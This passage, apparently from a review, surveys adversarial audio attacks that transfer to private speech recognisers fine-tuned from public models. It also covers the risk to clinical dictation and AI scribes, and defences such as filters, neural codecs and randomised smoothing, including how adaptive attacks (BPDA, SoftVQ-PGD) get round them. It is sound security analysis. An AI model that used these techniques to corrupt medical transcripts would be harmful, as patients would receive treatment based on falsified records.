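| Two with self-supervised pretraining on other or additional data | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

Agreement here is one minus the WER measured against the attacker's sentence, so a score of 81% means that roughly four words in five matched, not that 81% of the recordings produced the exact sentence. That is still far more than one would expect from the earlier DeepSpeech 2 results.

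Recognisers without pretraining tend to be less accurate, which could have confounded the comparison. Olivier and colleagues therefore compared two versions of wav2vec 2.0 with similar word error rates on clean speech. One was pretrained and then trained on only ten hours of transcribed speech (11.1%), and the other was trained on 960 hours without pretraining (11.3%). The team crafted audio on larger pretrained models and measured the share of characters in each version's output that matched the target. About 43% matched for the pretrained version, and 7% to 11% for the other. Two unrelated sentences match on 15% to 20% of their characters, so the attack on the version without pretraining failed completely.

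Their explanation is that a targeted attack transfers only when the two models rely on many of the same features of the sound, and that self-supervised pretraining leads different models to similar features. The models then have similar gradients, so they respond to the same small changes in the audio even though neither model's weights were copied from the other.

### From a public model to its private descendants

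Nafez and colleagues studied the case where an organisation fine-tunes its private model from the weights of a public one, which the attacker can also download. Their attack is untargeted and never queries the private model.

They fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages, taken from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The models were two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and Meta's MMS-1B, which covers more than 1,000 languages. For each recording in a test set of about four hours per language, they ran 50 steps of a PGD attack on the base model. The attack used momentum, so each step partly continued in the direction of earlier ones, and it halved the step size when progress stalled. The SNR was at least 27 dB.

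The table gives the WER of the privately fine-tuned models in percent, first on clean audio and then on audio crafted on the base model.

| Fine-tuned model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6 → 86.7 | 12.5 → 83.6 | 24.7 → 110.0 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 9.6 → 68.4 | 12.6 → 75.8 | 24.9 → 106.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 12.2 → 86.2 | 19.8 → 109.9 | 22.9 → 105.1 |
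| MMS-1B | 8.9 → 84.0 | 14.2 → 97.9 | 24.7 → 97.3 |

On average, the word error rate (WER) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Even in the mildest case, Polish on Whisper large-v3-turbo, the model made about two errors for every three words spoken. Whisper medium's WER rose from 15.8% to 96.3% in Finnish and from 20.7% to 94.3% in Vietnamese, although only around two and a half hours of training speech were available for each language. The results have no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much, but the effect is large and appears in every combination of model and language.

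Fine-tuning removes some of the damage. The same perturbations gave an average character error rate of about 75% on the base models and 48.3% on the fine-tuned ones. More fine-tuning didn't help much. In a separate experiment, Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of recordings from the Polish parliament, testing them after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. Accuracy on clean audio kept improving, but the word error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points over the whole range and was still about 82% at the end.

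This fine-tuning made a single pass through the data, and much longer or more aggressive training might change the model more. But an organisation that has fine-tuned Whisper on a few hundred hours of its own speech has no reason to think this protects the model from an attacker who has the original.

Whisper and the CTC models make different kinds of errors. Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Its decoder builds on its own earlier output, so it can drift into fluent text unrelated to the recording once the sound stops guiding it. It can also get stuck repeating itself. The CTC models produced broken words instead, such as "z biory ble o bfte" for the Polish "zbiory byty obfite". A reader would notice the broken words at once but might miss the fluent errors.

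### An attack that stopped at Whisper

*Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech called Semantic Gambit. The attacker records the first one to four seconds and transcribes them with a recogniser. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then predicts the next words. A small neural network uses the recorded sound, the transcript and the predicted words to generate a perturbation for a three-second stretch of upcoming speech. The whole process takes about 0.6 seconds. The experiments used audio files, with an SNR of 20 dB within the attacked stretch.

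Against wav2vec 2.0, the model used to train the network, WER rose from about 2% to as much as 35.6%. *Hearing the Unspoken* also tests the same perturbations on other recognisers without retraining. Across 12 combinations of listening time and delay, the perturbations raised HuBERT's WER from 2% on clean audio to an average of 11.3%, with a maximum of 19.05%. Perturbations from a network trained on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 an average WER of 8.4% and a maximum of 11.99%. These averages cover whole recordings, but the attack altered only three seconds of each. Within those three seconds, the median WER on HuBERT reached 55.6% in the strongest case.

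The four attacks tested had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper. Its clean WER was about 4%, and no attack raised it by more than about 1.5 points. The attacks were Semantic Gambit trained on wav2vec 2.0, the same attack trained on HuBERT, a version that used a transcript of the spoken words in place of the guess, and a universal perturbation. Whisper's average WER under each attack was between 4.37% and 4.58%. The median WER within the attacked three seconds was 0% in all 48 tests, so undamaged speech around them can't explain the low averages.

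### Shared weights, shared design or shared data?

Nafez and colleagues' private models started with the same weights as the surrogate and shared its design, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Some of Olivier and colleagues' other measurements can separate the effects of weights and design. For these, they crafted targeted audio on two versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base, one fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech and one on ten hours, and tested it on related models. The percentages show character-level agreement with the attacker's sentence.

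| Target | Crafted on the 960-hour version | Crafted on the 10-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained weights, 960 hours | 96.4% (same model) | 64.1% |
| Same pretrained weights, 10 hours | 42.6% | 99.1% (same model) |
| Same pretrained weights, 1 hour | 69.3% | 81.1% |
| Larger model, separate pretraining on the same 960 hours | 44.6% | 13.5% |
| Larger model, separate pretraining on 60,000 hours | 29.2% | 5.7% |
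| Same size, no pretraining | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Larger model, no pretraining | 8.1% | 4.6% |

A shared design is clearly not enough, since the attack failed on the Base model without pretraining, which has the same architecture and size as both surrogates. The attack worked with either surrogate when the target shared its weights. Audio from the poorer surrogate failed on all other models, but audio from the better one also partly worked on separately pretrained models. An attacker who has the target's base model can therefore succeed with a poor surrogate, but otherwise needs a good one.

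Olivier and colleagues didn't count results between models with the same pretrained weights as transfer, because the models are so closely related. But a private model fine-tuned from a public one has exactly this relationship to it. The attacks were also targeted, a case that Nafez and colleagues left out. In these experiments, an attacker could make a model closely related to the surrogate produce a transcript close to a chosen sentence, at least for short read sentences in English.

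Training data has a smaller effect. In Olivier and colleagues' main experiment, three of the four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining had learned from the same 960 hours of transcribed speech as the surrogates, but the targeted attack failed on them. Similar pretraining data seems to matter more. Agreement with the target was at least 50% for models pretrained on audiobooks, as the surrogates were, and about 20% for the other two. Those two also differed in other ways, such as size and the amount of transcribed speech, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the data.

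### Does a different architecture protect the target?

*Hearing the Unspoken* attributes the result on Whisper to the model's design. Whisper's decoder can fill in damaged words from context, and it takes a spectrogram as input, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the waveform directly. Whisper also processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, including the clean speech on both sides of the attack.

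These explanations are reasonable for this attack, but they don't show that audio crafted on CTC models is harmless to encoder–decoder models in general. Speech2Text, one of the recognisers in Olivier and colleagues' main experiment, also has an encoder and a decoder and works from a spectrogram. Audio crafted on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT raised its WER from 3.5% on clean speech to 63.3%, with a perturbation a tenth as powerful as Semantic Gambit's. ZQ-Attack made OpenAI's Whisper service output exact commands without using Whisper as a surrogate, although traces of the spoken command in its audio probably helped.

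Context may mislead the decoder as well as help it. When only three seconds are damaged, the decoder can use the clean audio on either side to fill the gap. But in Nafez and colleagues' attack the perturbation covers the whole recording, so the decoder has only damaged sound and its own earlier mistakes as context, and relying on them may produce the invented subtitles.

Studies disagree on whether wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT is the better surrogate. *Hearing the Unspoken* suggests that perturbations crafted on wav2vec 2.0 are a broader threat because of how that model learns during pretraining. Olivier and colleagues found instead that the large version of HuBERT was the best surrogate by a wide margin. Audio crafted on it reached 72% agreement with the target on wav2vec 2.0, while audio crafted on wav2vec 2.0 reached 49% on HuBERT. Which model is the better surrogate seems to depend on the attack,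 so a vendor can't rule out a threat just because its product is unlike one public model.

Adversarial audio can also transfer between systems other than speech recognisers. AudioHijack, an attack from April 2026, transferred from open audio-language models to commercial voice agents. Because voice agents interpret and respond to speech instead of only transcribing it, this result is a reason to test them separately and is weak evidence about dictation software.

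### The attacker's goal and what the attacker knows

Much of the disagreement between the older studies comes from whether the attacker wanted specific words (a targeted attack) or just a wrong transcript (an untargeted one). Olivier and colleagues measured both in a single experiment. On the four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, the same audio almost never produced the attacker's words, yet it made most of the transcript wrong. Houdini's success on Google Voice and the failures on DeepSpeech 2 are therefore compatible.

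But an easier goal doesn't guarantee success, because Semantic Gambit was untargeted too and still failed on Whisper. It differs from Nafez and colleagues' attack in the effort spent on each recording:

| | Nafez and colleagues | *Hearing the Unspoken* |
|---|---|---|
| Relation of surrogate to target | Target fine-tuned from the surrogate | Separate models |
| What the attacker has | The whole recording and its correct transcript | The first one to four seconds |
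| How the attacker makes the perturbation | 50 gradient steps on each recording | One pass through a trained network |
| Part of the recording altered | All of it | Three seconds |
| SNR | At least 27 dB | 20 dB in the altered part |

Loudness can't explain the different outcomes, since the attack that failed on Whisper was the louder one. Not knowing the upcoming words is an unlikely reason, because the version given a transcript of them did no better on Whisper. The remaining possible reasons are the relation between the models, the short stretch of audio under attack and the lack of optimisation for each recording. No published comparison changes these one at a time.

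One result in *Hearing the Unspoken* suggests that an attack's success depends on how well it is optimised. Its offline comparison used PGD with access to the complete recording and the correct transcript, but reached a WER of only 17% on wav2vec 2.0, below Semantic Gambit's 35.6%. An attacker with full information should do at least as well as one who is guessing, so this PGD attack was probably far from the strongest possible. The four attacks tried on Whisper also didn't include PGD. The study is good evidence that Whisper-small resists this kind of real-time attack from CTC surrogates, but it provides little evidence about attackers who can spend an hour working on a saved recording.

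Once an attacker has the right base model, more elaborate methods for improving transfer add little. Nafez and colleagues tried several such methods on models they had trained to resist attacks from the base model. Applying small random changes to the audio at each step, such as shifting or stretching it, raised the word error rate of the Polish Whisper medium model from 24.2% to 26.0%.

Knowing how the organisation trained its model helped the attacker much more. On the same Polish model, an attacker who built a surrogate by applying the same training procedure to other public speech reached a WER of 44.1%. With the organisation's own training data as well, the WER was 48.6%, and with the private model's parameters it was 57.5%. Part of the jump to 44.1% comes from the defence, which concentrates on attacks made on the base model. Keeping the training data secret lowered the WER by less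 than five points, so it offers little protection if the base model and the training method are public.

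## Why does this kind of attacker matter for medical speech recognition?

Clinicians use speech recognition to dictate letters, draft notes, handle telephone calls and control equipment. They usually buy it from vendors that keep their models private, so neither the hospital nor an attacker can inspect the models. The harm hostile audio could do depends on how sound reaches the recogniser and whether anyone checks the text before it affects a patient.

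### Dictation

Huynh and colleagues describe medical dictation as slow and repetitive, with a vocabulary that includes thousands of drug names. Some of those names sound alike, so a small error can replace one drug name with another in a sentence that still makes sense.

A clinician often dictates alone, so an outsider has few chances to play sound into the microphone. The saved recording is a better target, because someone who can alter the file before the recogniser processes it has all the speech in advance and can spend hours on the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues assumed much the same conditions in their attack on private models. The attacker might be an employee covering up a mistake, someone with a stake in a lawsuit, or an extortionist threatening to corrupt a hospital's records.

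A wrong dose or a missing "no" in a transcript could reach another doctor in a referral letter. The main safeguard is that the person who dictated the text usually reads it before signing, and they know what they meant to say. This safeguard is weaker if they read the letter days later or sign a whole batch at the end of a shift.

### AI scribes

In an AI scribe, a large language model turns the transcript of a consultation into a draft note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft, a process that *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes at the Cleveland Clinic. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports that some scribes also write referrals and discharge letters or fill in parts of the patient's record. One wrong transcript can therefore affect several documents.

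Scribes have spread quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) looked at the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, in June 2025. It counted 62.6% of them as adopters. The share in regular use may be lower, because the count included every hospital in a health system that had introduced a scribe or was introducing one. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations, so an attack on one of them could work at many hospitals.

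Large deployments exist elsewhere too. In Alberta, 198 emergency physicians used an open-source scribe for 22,148 sessions in eight months (*Berta*, 2026). *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital network that had used a scribe 2.3 million times. NHS England announced a registry of 19 self-certified suppliers in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). In July 2026, it said it would support a national rollout, starting with hospital appointments that don't need an overnight stay.

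*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025 and found that 14% were using an AI scribe. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one. The gap may reflect growth in use, differences in who answered, or both. Current users in the later survey relied on a scribe for an average of 60% of their consultations.

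The microphone is often an ordinary phone or tablet, which picks up anything audible in the room, including sound from a relative's phone. At one US university health system, physicians ran Abridge on an iPhone or iPad, according to *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. Hidden audio makes more sense for a third party who wants to damage the record of someone else's appointment than for the patient. A patient who wanted a false record to support a compensation claim could more easily lie to the doctor.

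Live conversation is difficult to attack, but *Beyond human ears* notes that some scribes process a recording after the appointment. Anyone with access to that recording could tamper with it just as they could with a dictation file.

The clinician who reviews the draft note has to check it largely from memory of the conversation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 GPs using scribes saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. These figures include only the errors the doctors noticed. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, warns that clinicians under time pressure review drafts less carefully once the drafts seem good enough. A missed error may persist for years, because clinicians often copy old notes into new ones.

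Other software may also act on the note. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call scribes a "gateway technology" because they determine what information later systems, including other AI tools, receive. Some doctors already use scribes for more than notes. Of the 216 current users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues, 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as possible diagnoses, and 4% mentioned prescriptions. In these cases, a wrong transcript could influence treatment before anyone finishes checking the note.

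### Telephone services

An automated telephone line might transcribe what a caller wants and then book an appointment, take a repeat prescription request or pass an urgent call to a nurse. Callers control the sound they send, so an attacker doesn't have to enter a building or break into a computer. However, the phone network's compression makes the attack harder.

An attacker is more likely to want to disrupt other people's calls than to hide a command in their own, because a caller can simply say what they want. Noise near a caller, like the universal perturbation that Reif and colleagues designed for maritime radio, could make a request for urgent help unintelligible to the software. Any wrong transcript would be enough for the attack to succeed. If the software routes calls by itself, nobody may read the transcript until after the delay has done harm. Passing unclear calls to a person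 is much safer, provided that the bad transcript looks unclear, but the fluent sentences that Whisper invents might not look unclear.

### Voice commands

A surgeon who has to keep their hands sterile might use speech to change the image on a screen, adjust the lights or move a camera. The recogniser's output triggers the action directly, so the team has no draft to review and can catch an error only after it has happened, even if they notice it at once.

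The attacker needs a loudspeaker within range and has to make the recogniser output one particular command. This is easier than inserting a sentence into a note because commands are short and fixed. NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack both hid commands in songs, and some surgical teams play music while they work. But a saboteur who can play audio in an operating theatre could probably do damage in simpler ways. If the system asks for confirmation before any risky action, the attacker also has to get a second command recognised at the right moment.

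The adoption studies above count scribes, so they give no indication of how many hospitals use voice commands or automated telephone lines.

### What an attacker can find out about a medical recogniser

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) considers white-box attacks, which require access to the model, improbable in medicine because vendors disclose so little about their products. It adds that transfer attacks, which are developed on a surrogate model, limit the protection this secrecy offers. The paper is about medical images, but the same reasoning applies to speech if the attacker has a suitable surrogate.

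At least one vendor, Nabla, has named the public model it started from. Nabla sells AI scribes in France and the United States, and says it used Whisper as the baseline for its own recogniser, which it trained with 7,000 hours of medical audio. In an earlier technical post, it reported that fine-tuned versions of Whisper large did better than commercial services, particularly on medical terms. Fortune (2024) reported in October that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool, even though OpenAI recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla has since put the number of clinicians at over 45,000.

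Nafez and colleagues studied this relationship between public and private models, but their results don't show that Nabla's product is vulnerable. They fine-tuned on at most 1,000 hours, a seventh of Nabla's figure, and Nabla may have trained its model very differently. Nabla ran 187 recordings from a study of Whisper's hallucinations through its recogniser, and its reviewers found no invented text, which suggests that fine-tuning removed one of Whisper's spontaneous faults. But the recordings contained no adversarial perturbations, so the test doesn't show whether the model resists them. A model can lose such a fault while still responding to the same small changes in the sound as Whisper. Vendors can also replace their models at any time, so a statement about a model's origin may not describe the current product.

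The origin of other vendors' speech recognisers is harder to establish. Abridge refers to its own recogniser, which could mean a model trained from scratch or one fine-tuned from a public model. The surveys of US hospitals and British GPs list products such as DAX Copilot, Heidi Health and Accurx Scribe without identifying the recognisers behind them. A hospital that doesn't know the base model can't tell which public models would be useful to an attacker, but the attacker can try several and needs only one to work. Berta is unusual because its code is public, so anyone can study how the platform is built, although Alberta runs a customised version.

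An attacker may also be able to query the product by becoming a customer. The GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey used 34 different scribes. Among current users, 63% had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation and 26% because their practice had commissioned it. A few users mentioned free trials. If a doctor can sign up for a scribe without involving their employer, an attacker may be able to do the same and test recordings without access to the hospital's systems. Testing would be slow if the product shows only the finished note, because the language model can hide small changes in the transcript.

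### Small changes in word error rate can hide clinical harm

Word error rate (WER) does not measure whether an error changes the meaning, and averaging over a long consultation makes serious errors even harder to notice. One wrong dose among 1,500 words raises WER by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two can diverge. They took 272 recorded consultations, about 52 hours in total, in which people played patient and doctor. They added background noise to each, transcribed the clean and noisy versions with Whisper large-v3, and gave the transcripts to a language model, Qwen3, which produced a structured record and an urgency rating. The language model, its instructions and its settings stayed the same, so the noise was the only deliberate difference between the two versions. The experiment did not include any attacks.

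One type of noise was a steady background from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and the other was recorded speech, to imitate people talking nearby. Physicians checked and corrected a list of the medical facts in each consultation, and another language model, GPT-5.2, used this list to score every record from 1 to 5. Records that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning they contained at least one major error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk.

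| Steady background noise | WER | Unsafe records | Same urgency rating as with clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54% | 13.60% | – |
| 15 dB SNR | 17.25% | 27.21% | 93.01% |
| 10 dB SNR | 18.02% | 25.74% | 92.65% |
| 5 dB SNR | 20.63% | 40.44% | 91.54% |

At 15 dB, the mildest level, the WER rose by 0.71 percentage points, or about one extra error in every 140 words. The number of unsafe records doubled from 37 to 74. Most urgency ratings didn't change, so a hospital that checked only whether the system gave consistent ratings would have missed the problem.

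Many of the damaging errors were small. "I don't see that larger circular rash" lost its "don't". "Two hours" of intense pain became "two days", and the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb before feeling breathless became "three or four steps". Background speech did much more damage. Even at 15 dB, 66.91% of the records were unsafe, and some transcripts contained symptoms or drugs that the patient had never mentioned.

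The exact doubling deserves some caution because GPT-5.2 did the scoring, and Jiang and colleagues describe physicians checking the list of facts but not the scores. The unsafe rate was also slightly lower at 10 dB than at 15 dB, which suggests that chance affects which words the system gets wrong. Another of their measures looks even worse, with new false warnings about critical problems in 44.12% of the consultations at 15 dB. But this measure counts the false warnings that noise adds and ignores those it removes, so changes to the transcript can only raise it. The unsafe rate is a fairer comparison because it can rise or fall.

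Repetition in conversation can also protect the note. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models that write clinical notes by putting errors directly into the transcripts, so it didn't test hostile audio either. Repetition elsewhere in the conversation often limited the damage, with a recovery rate of 38.6%. Substitutions such as a reversed negation or a similar-sounding medical term were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them.

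This protection would probably be weaker against an attacker. Ordinary noise might damage one mention of an allergy and leave the next intact, but a perturbation that covers the whole recording can affect every mention. An attacker who knows the recording could also target a fact that comes up only once. Nafez and colleagues' perturbations made most of the transcript wrong with about a sixteenth of the power of Jiang and colleagues' mildest noise. Neither team measured how an attack affects the finished note, so the clinical harm from hostile audio can only be extrapolated from these separate results.

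Checking the note against the transcript helps only with errors that the language model introduced. Jiang and colleagues tried a version of their system that had to support each important claim with an exact quotation from the transcript. With the loudest background speech, this requirement reduced the share of unsafe records from 91.54% to 70.96%. But if the transcript wrongly reads "two days", the system can quote it exactly and still be wrong about what the patient said.

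### How likely is an attack?

Few attackers would probably bother with adversarial audio. Someone who wants to falsify a medical record can lie to the doctor, steal a password or bribe an employee. Ransomware will disrupt a hospital more thoroughly than a bad transcript. Anyone who can alter stored recordings may also be able to alter the notes.

Attacks through the air also remain difficult. ZQ-Attack's loudspeaker test took place at close range in a quiet office, while a consulting room has echoes, several voices and perhaps a phone on a desk. Elsayed reports that the distance and angle of the microphone can noticeably reduce a recogniser's accuracy, and the same conditions would distort a carefully tuned perturbation. Semantic Gambit targets live speech, but its published tests used only audio files.

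Zheng, Fang, Sun and their respective colleagues attacked general-purpose services and voice assistants, so the published attacks don't show that anyone has attacked a medical product this way.

However, a lack of reported incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary transcription error. A third of GPs who use scribes see errors often or always, so one more would not stand out. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, point out that such errors disproportionately affect some patients, including those with speech disorders. Staff would be even less likely to suspect an attack if one of these patients had a garbled transcript.

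This resemblance to ordinary error is also an attacker's best reason to choose audio. Editing a patient's record directly may leave an entry in the access log, but altered audio leads to a note that a clinician has reviewed and signed. Elsayed points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of their notes even though the vendor controls the system, so the blame could easily fall on the doctor. An attacker who has learned to fool one popular product can also try the same method wherever that product is used, which isn't true of bribing an employee.

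Stored recordings seem the most exposed, because the attacker can work on the exact audio and doesn't need to play anything in a room. Voice commands that take effect without confirmation are also a concern, but only where an attacker can get a loudspeaker close enough. Live consultations are probably the hardest to manipulate to produce a specific result. In most hospitals, ordinary recognition errors are likely to harm more patients than attackers will.

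Even so, Mercolli and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are useful where nobody expects an attack, because they test how a system behaves in the worst case. Jiang and colleagues' results support doing the same for speech. A recogniser can look stable in a noise test that reports only average WER while the number of dangerous records doubles. Testers can use adversarial audio to search for the small changes in sound that cause the most serious errors.

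## Can the audio be cleaned before it is transcribed?

A hospital that buys transcription from a vendor can't retrain the recogniser, but it may be able to process recordings before sending them. This processing, called purification, is meant to remove the perturbation while keeping the speech. The methods range from simple filters to generative models that rebuild the sound. All of them also change ordinary recordings, which make up nearly everything a hospital records, so a small loss of accuracy on clean speech can outweigh a large gain under attack.

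How well cleaning works depends heavily on whether the attacker took it into account. Many of its published successes come from tests against non-adaptive attacks, which ignore the cleaning step. An attacker who queries the service adapts to the cleaning without knowing it exists, because every transcript they get back comes from cleaned audio. A zero-query attacker has to guess whether and how the audio is cleaned.

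### Filters

A low-pass filter removes everything above a chosen frequency. Like smoothing and downsampling, it relies on the perturbation being in fine detail that isn't needed to understand the speech, which is often true if the attacker didn't account for the filter. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attacked the small version of Whisper with PGD and got a WER of 61.06%. A low-pass filter reduced this to 16.28%, and on clean speech it raised the WER only from 4.75% to 6.45%.

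An attacker who knows about the filter can put the perturbation at frequencies the filter lets through. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested five filters on a network that recognises spoken digits (*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, 2023). The filters lowered accuracy on clean audio by at most one percentage point. But against an adaptive attacker who had the network's parameters, accuracy was 1% with every filter, the same as with no filter.

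They also ran FAKEBOB, a query-based attack that estimates the gradient from the network's scores. With their settings, it can send about 40,000 trial recordings for each one it alters. Accuracy was 21% without a filter and between 16% and 24% with one, so the filters gave no real protection against this black-box attacker either. This is consistent with ZQ-Attack's success against smoothing and downsampling on commercial services.

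### Compression, from MP3 to neural codecs

Lossy compression such as MP3 saves space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. A perturbation that listeners can't hear may consist partly of such detail, so compressing and decompressing a recording could remove some of the attack.

Neural codecs do the same job with trained networks. An encoder turns the audio into lists of numbers, a quantiser replaces these with entries from fixed tables called codebooks, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. Most neural codecs use several codebooks in a row, each of which records what the previous ones missed. If $E$ is the encoder, $G$ the decoder and $\mathcal{C}_k$ the $k$-th codebook, then

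$$r_1 = E(x), \qquad q_k = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{C}_k} \|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k, \qquad \hat{x} = G\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{N} q_k\Big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the remainder still to be recorded, $q_k$ is the nearest entry in the codebook, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt audio. This method is called residual vector quantisation.

A made-up example with single numbers shows how the codec can erase a perturbation. Suppose the encoder outputs 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, and its nearest entry to 2.3 is 2, which leaves 0.3. The third contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and its nearest entry is 0.5, so the codec represents 7.3 as 5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.5. If a perturbation had changed the encoder's output to 7.4, the codec would have picked the same three entries, and the perturbation would have been erased.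 A fourth codebook with steps of 0.1 would preserve the perturbation, because the codec would then represent 7.3 and 7.4 as different numbers.

A codec with too few codebooks therefore damages the speech, while one with too many preserves the attack. Prescott and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with three public codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi), using between 2 and 32 codebooks. Their first tests assumed an attacker who had the recogniser's parameters but didn't know about the codec. In several settings, the word error rate (WER) was lowest at an intermediate number of codebooks.

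The next table gives their results for 1,000 recordings of read English with a small perturbation. Uncompressed speech at 16 bits per sample and 16,000 samples per second takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), so the compression is severe in every row but the first.

| Cleaning step | WER, Whisper base | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 16.7% |
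| DAC, 4.5 kbps | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kbps | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbps | 8.9% | 5.2% |

On unattacked audio with no cleaning step, the WER was 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0, so Mimi removed most of the damage. MP3 halved Whisper's error rate but made wav2vec 2.0's considerably worse. The attack had done little harm to wav2vec 2.0, and such heavy MP3 compression probably damaged the speech more than the perturbation had. A cleaning step that helps one recogniser can therefore hurt another, and a hospital that doesn't know which recogniser its vendor runs can't tell in advance whether the step will help or hurt.

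### Attacking through the codec

An adaptive attacker needs gradients through the whole chain, but the quantiser's gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the choice of codebook entry unchanged. The usual workaround, known as BPDA, is to run the real codec but compute the gradient as if it had returned the audio unchanged. Prescott and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording.

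The neural codecs appeared to work very well against this attack. With a perturbation limit five times the table's, Whisper's WER was about 7% with each of the three, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary PGD attack on the undefended model. MP3 did badly at ten times the table's limit, where Whisper's WER was 104.7%, compared with 82.1% for PGD on the undefended model. The samples differed in size and the MP3 figure is uncertain by about 17 points, but there is no sign that MP3 still helped.

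The good results for neural codecs turned out to reflect a poor attack. The loss that the attacker was trying to raise had barely moved, which means that the optimisation had made little progress. Prescott and colleagues therefore built a second attack, SoftVQ-PGD, that models the quantiser. In place of the single nearest entry, it uses a weighted average of all the entries in the codebook:

$$w_{k,j} = \frac{\exp(-\|r_k - e_{k,j}\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell} \exp(-\|r_k - e_{k,\ell}\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

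The weight $w_{k,j}$ of entry $e_{k,j}$ is large if the entry is close to the remainder $r_k$. When $\tau$ is large, many entries contribute and the output changes smoothly with the input, which gives a useful gradient. The attacker gradually lowers $\tau$ until the average almost equals the nearest entry. The real codec, which selects only the nearest entry, then processes the finished audio.

This attack caused substantially more errors at small and intermediate numbers of codebooks and largely removed the advantage of the intermediate settings. Prescott and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the exact loss of protection is hard to determine. They also used one fixed schedule for $\tau$ and say their results do not show the worst case.

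The attacker in all these tests had access to the recogniser's gradients. A black-box attacker could run the same method on a public base model with a public codec in front of it and hope that the resulting audio transfers to the target, but the study did not test this. The study does show that a defender shouldn't choose a codec setting by testing it against an attack that ignores the codec.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

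Another approach, called randomised smoothing, is to add random noise to the recording. If the noise is much louder than the perturbation, a clean recording and its adversarial version become hard to tell apart. The method works well for image classifiers, which can classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common label.

Voting on whole transcripts is difficult because they rarely match. With noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically give 100 different transcripts, according to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. The paper's solution is to vote on each word. The defender makes 16 copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, and transcribes them all. A program called ROVER then lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. For example, if the transcripts are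 "take two tablets", "take ten tablets" and "take two tablet", the vote gives "take two tablets".

The recogniser also has to handle the added noise, which is loud. The SNR was 10 to 14 dB at the lower noise setting and 7 to 11 dB at the higher one. One version of the defence fine-tunes the recogniser on noisy speech. An off-the-shelf version leaves the recogniser unchanged and uses a standard noise-reduction filter. On clean recordings, the WER of DeepSpeech 2 was 9.7% without the defence. With fine-tuning it was 9% or 12%, depending on the noise setting, and with the filter it was 14% or 26%. A hospital that can't retrain its vendor's model would have to use the filter, despite the higher WER.

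The tests used adaptive attackers with full access to the model. A targeted attack still brought the transcript close to the chosen sentence every time, but it needed a much louder perturbation. The average SNR was 27 dB without a defence, 16 dB with MP3, and 14 or 8 dB with smoothing and fine-tuning. At 8 dB, the perturbation has about a sixth of the speech's power, and anyone would hear it.

The paper concludes that its strongest defence resists every attack that uses inaudible noise, but its own figures for untargeted attacks cast doubt on this. One fine-tuned version had a WER of 46% with noise at 30 dB and 60% at 25 dB, levels the paper considers hard to notice. The attack in these tests averaged its gradients over 16 random copies. Without this averaging, the WERs were 39% and 54%, which would have made the defence look better than it was.

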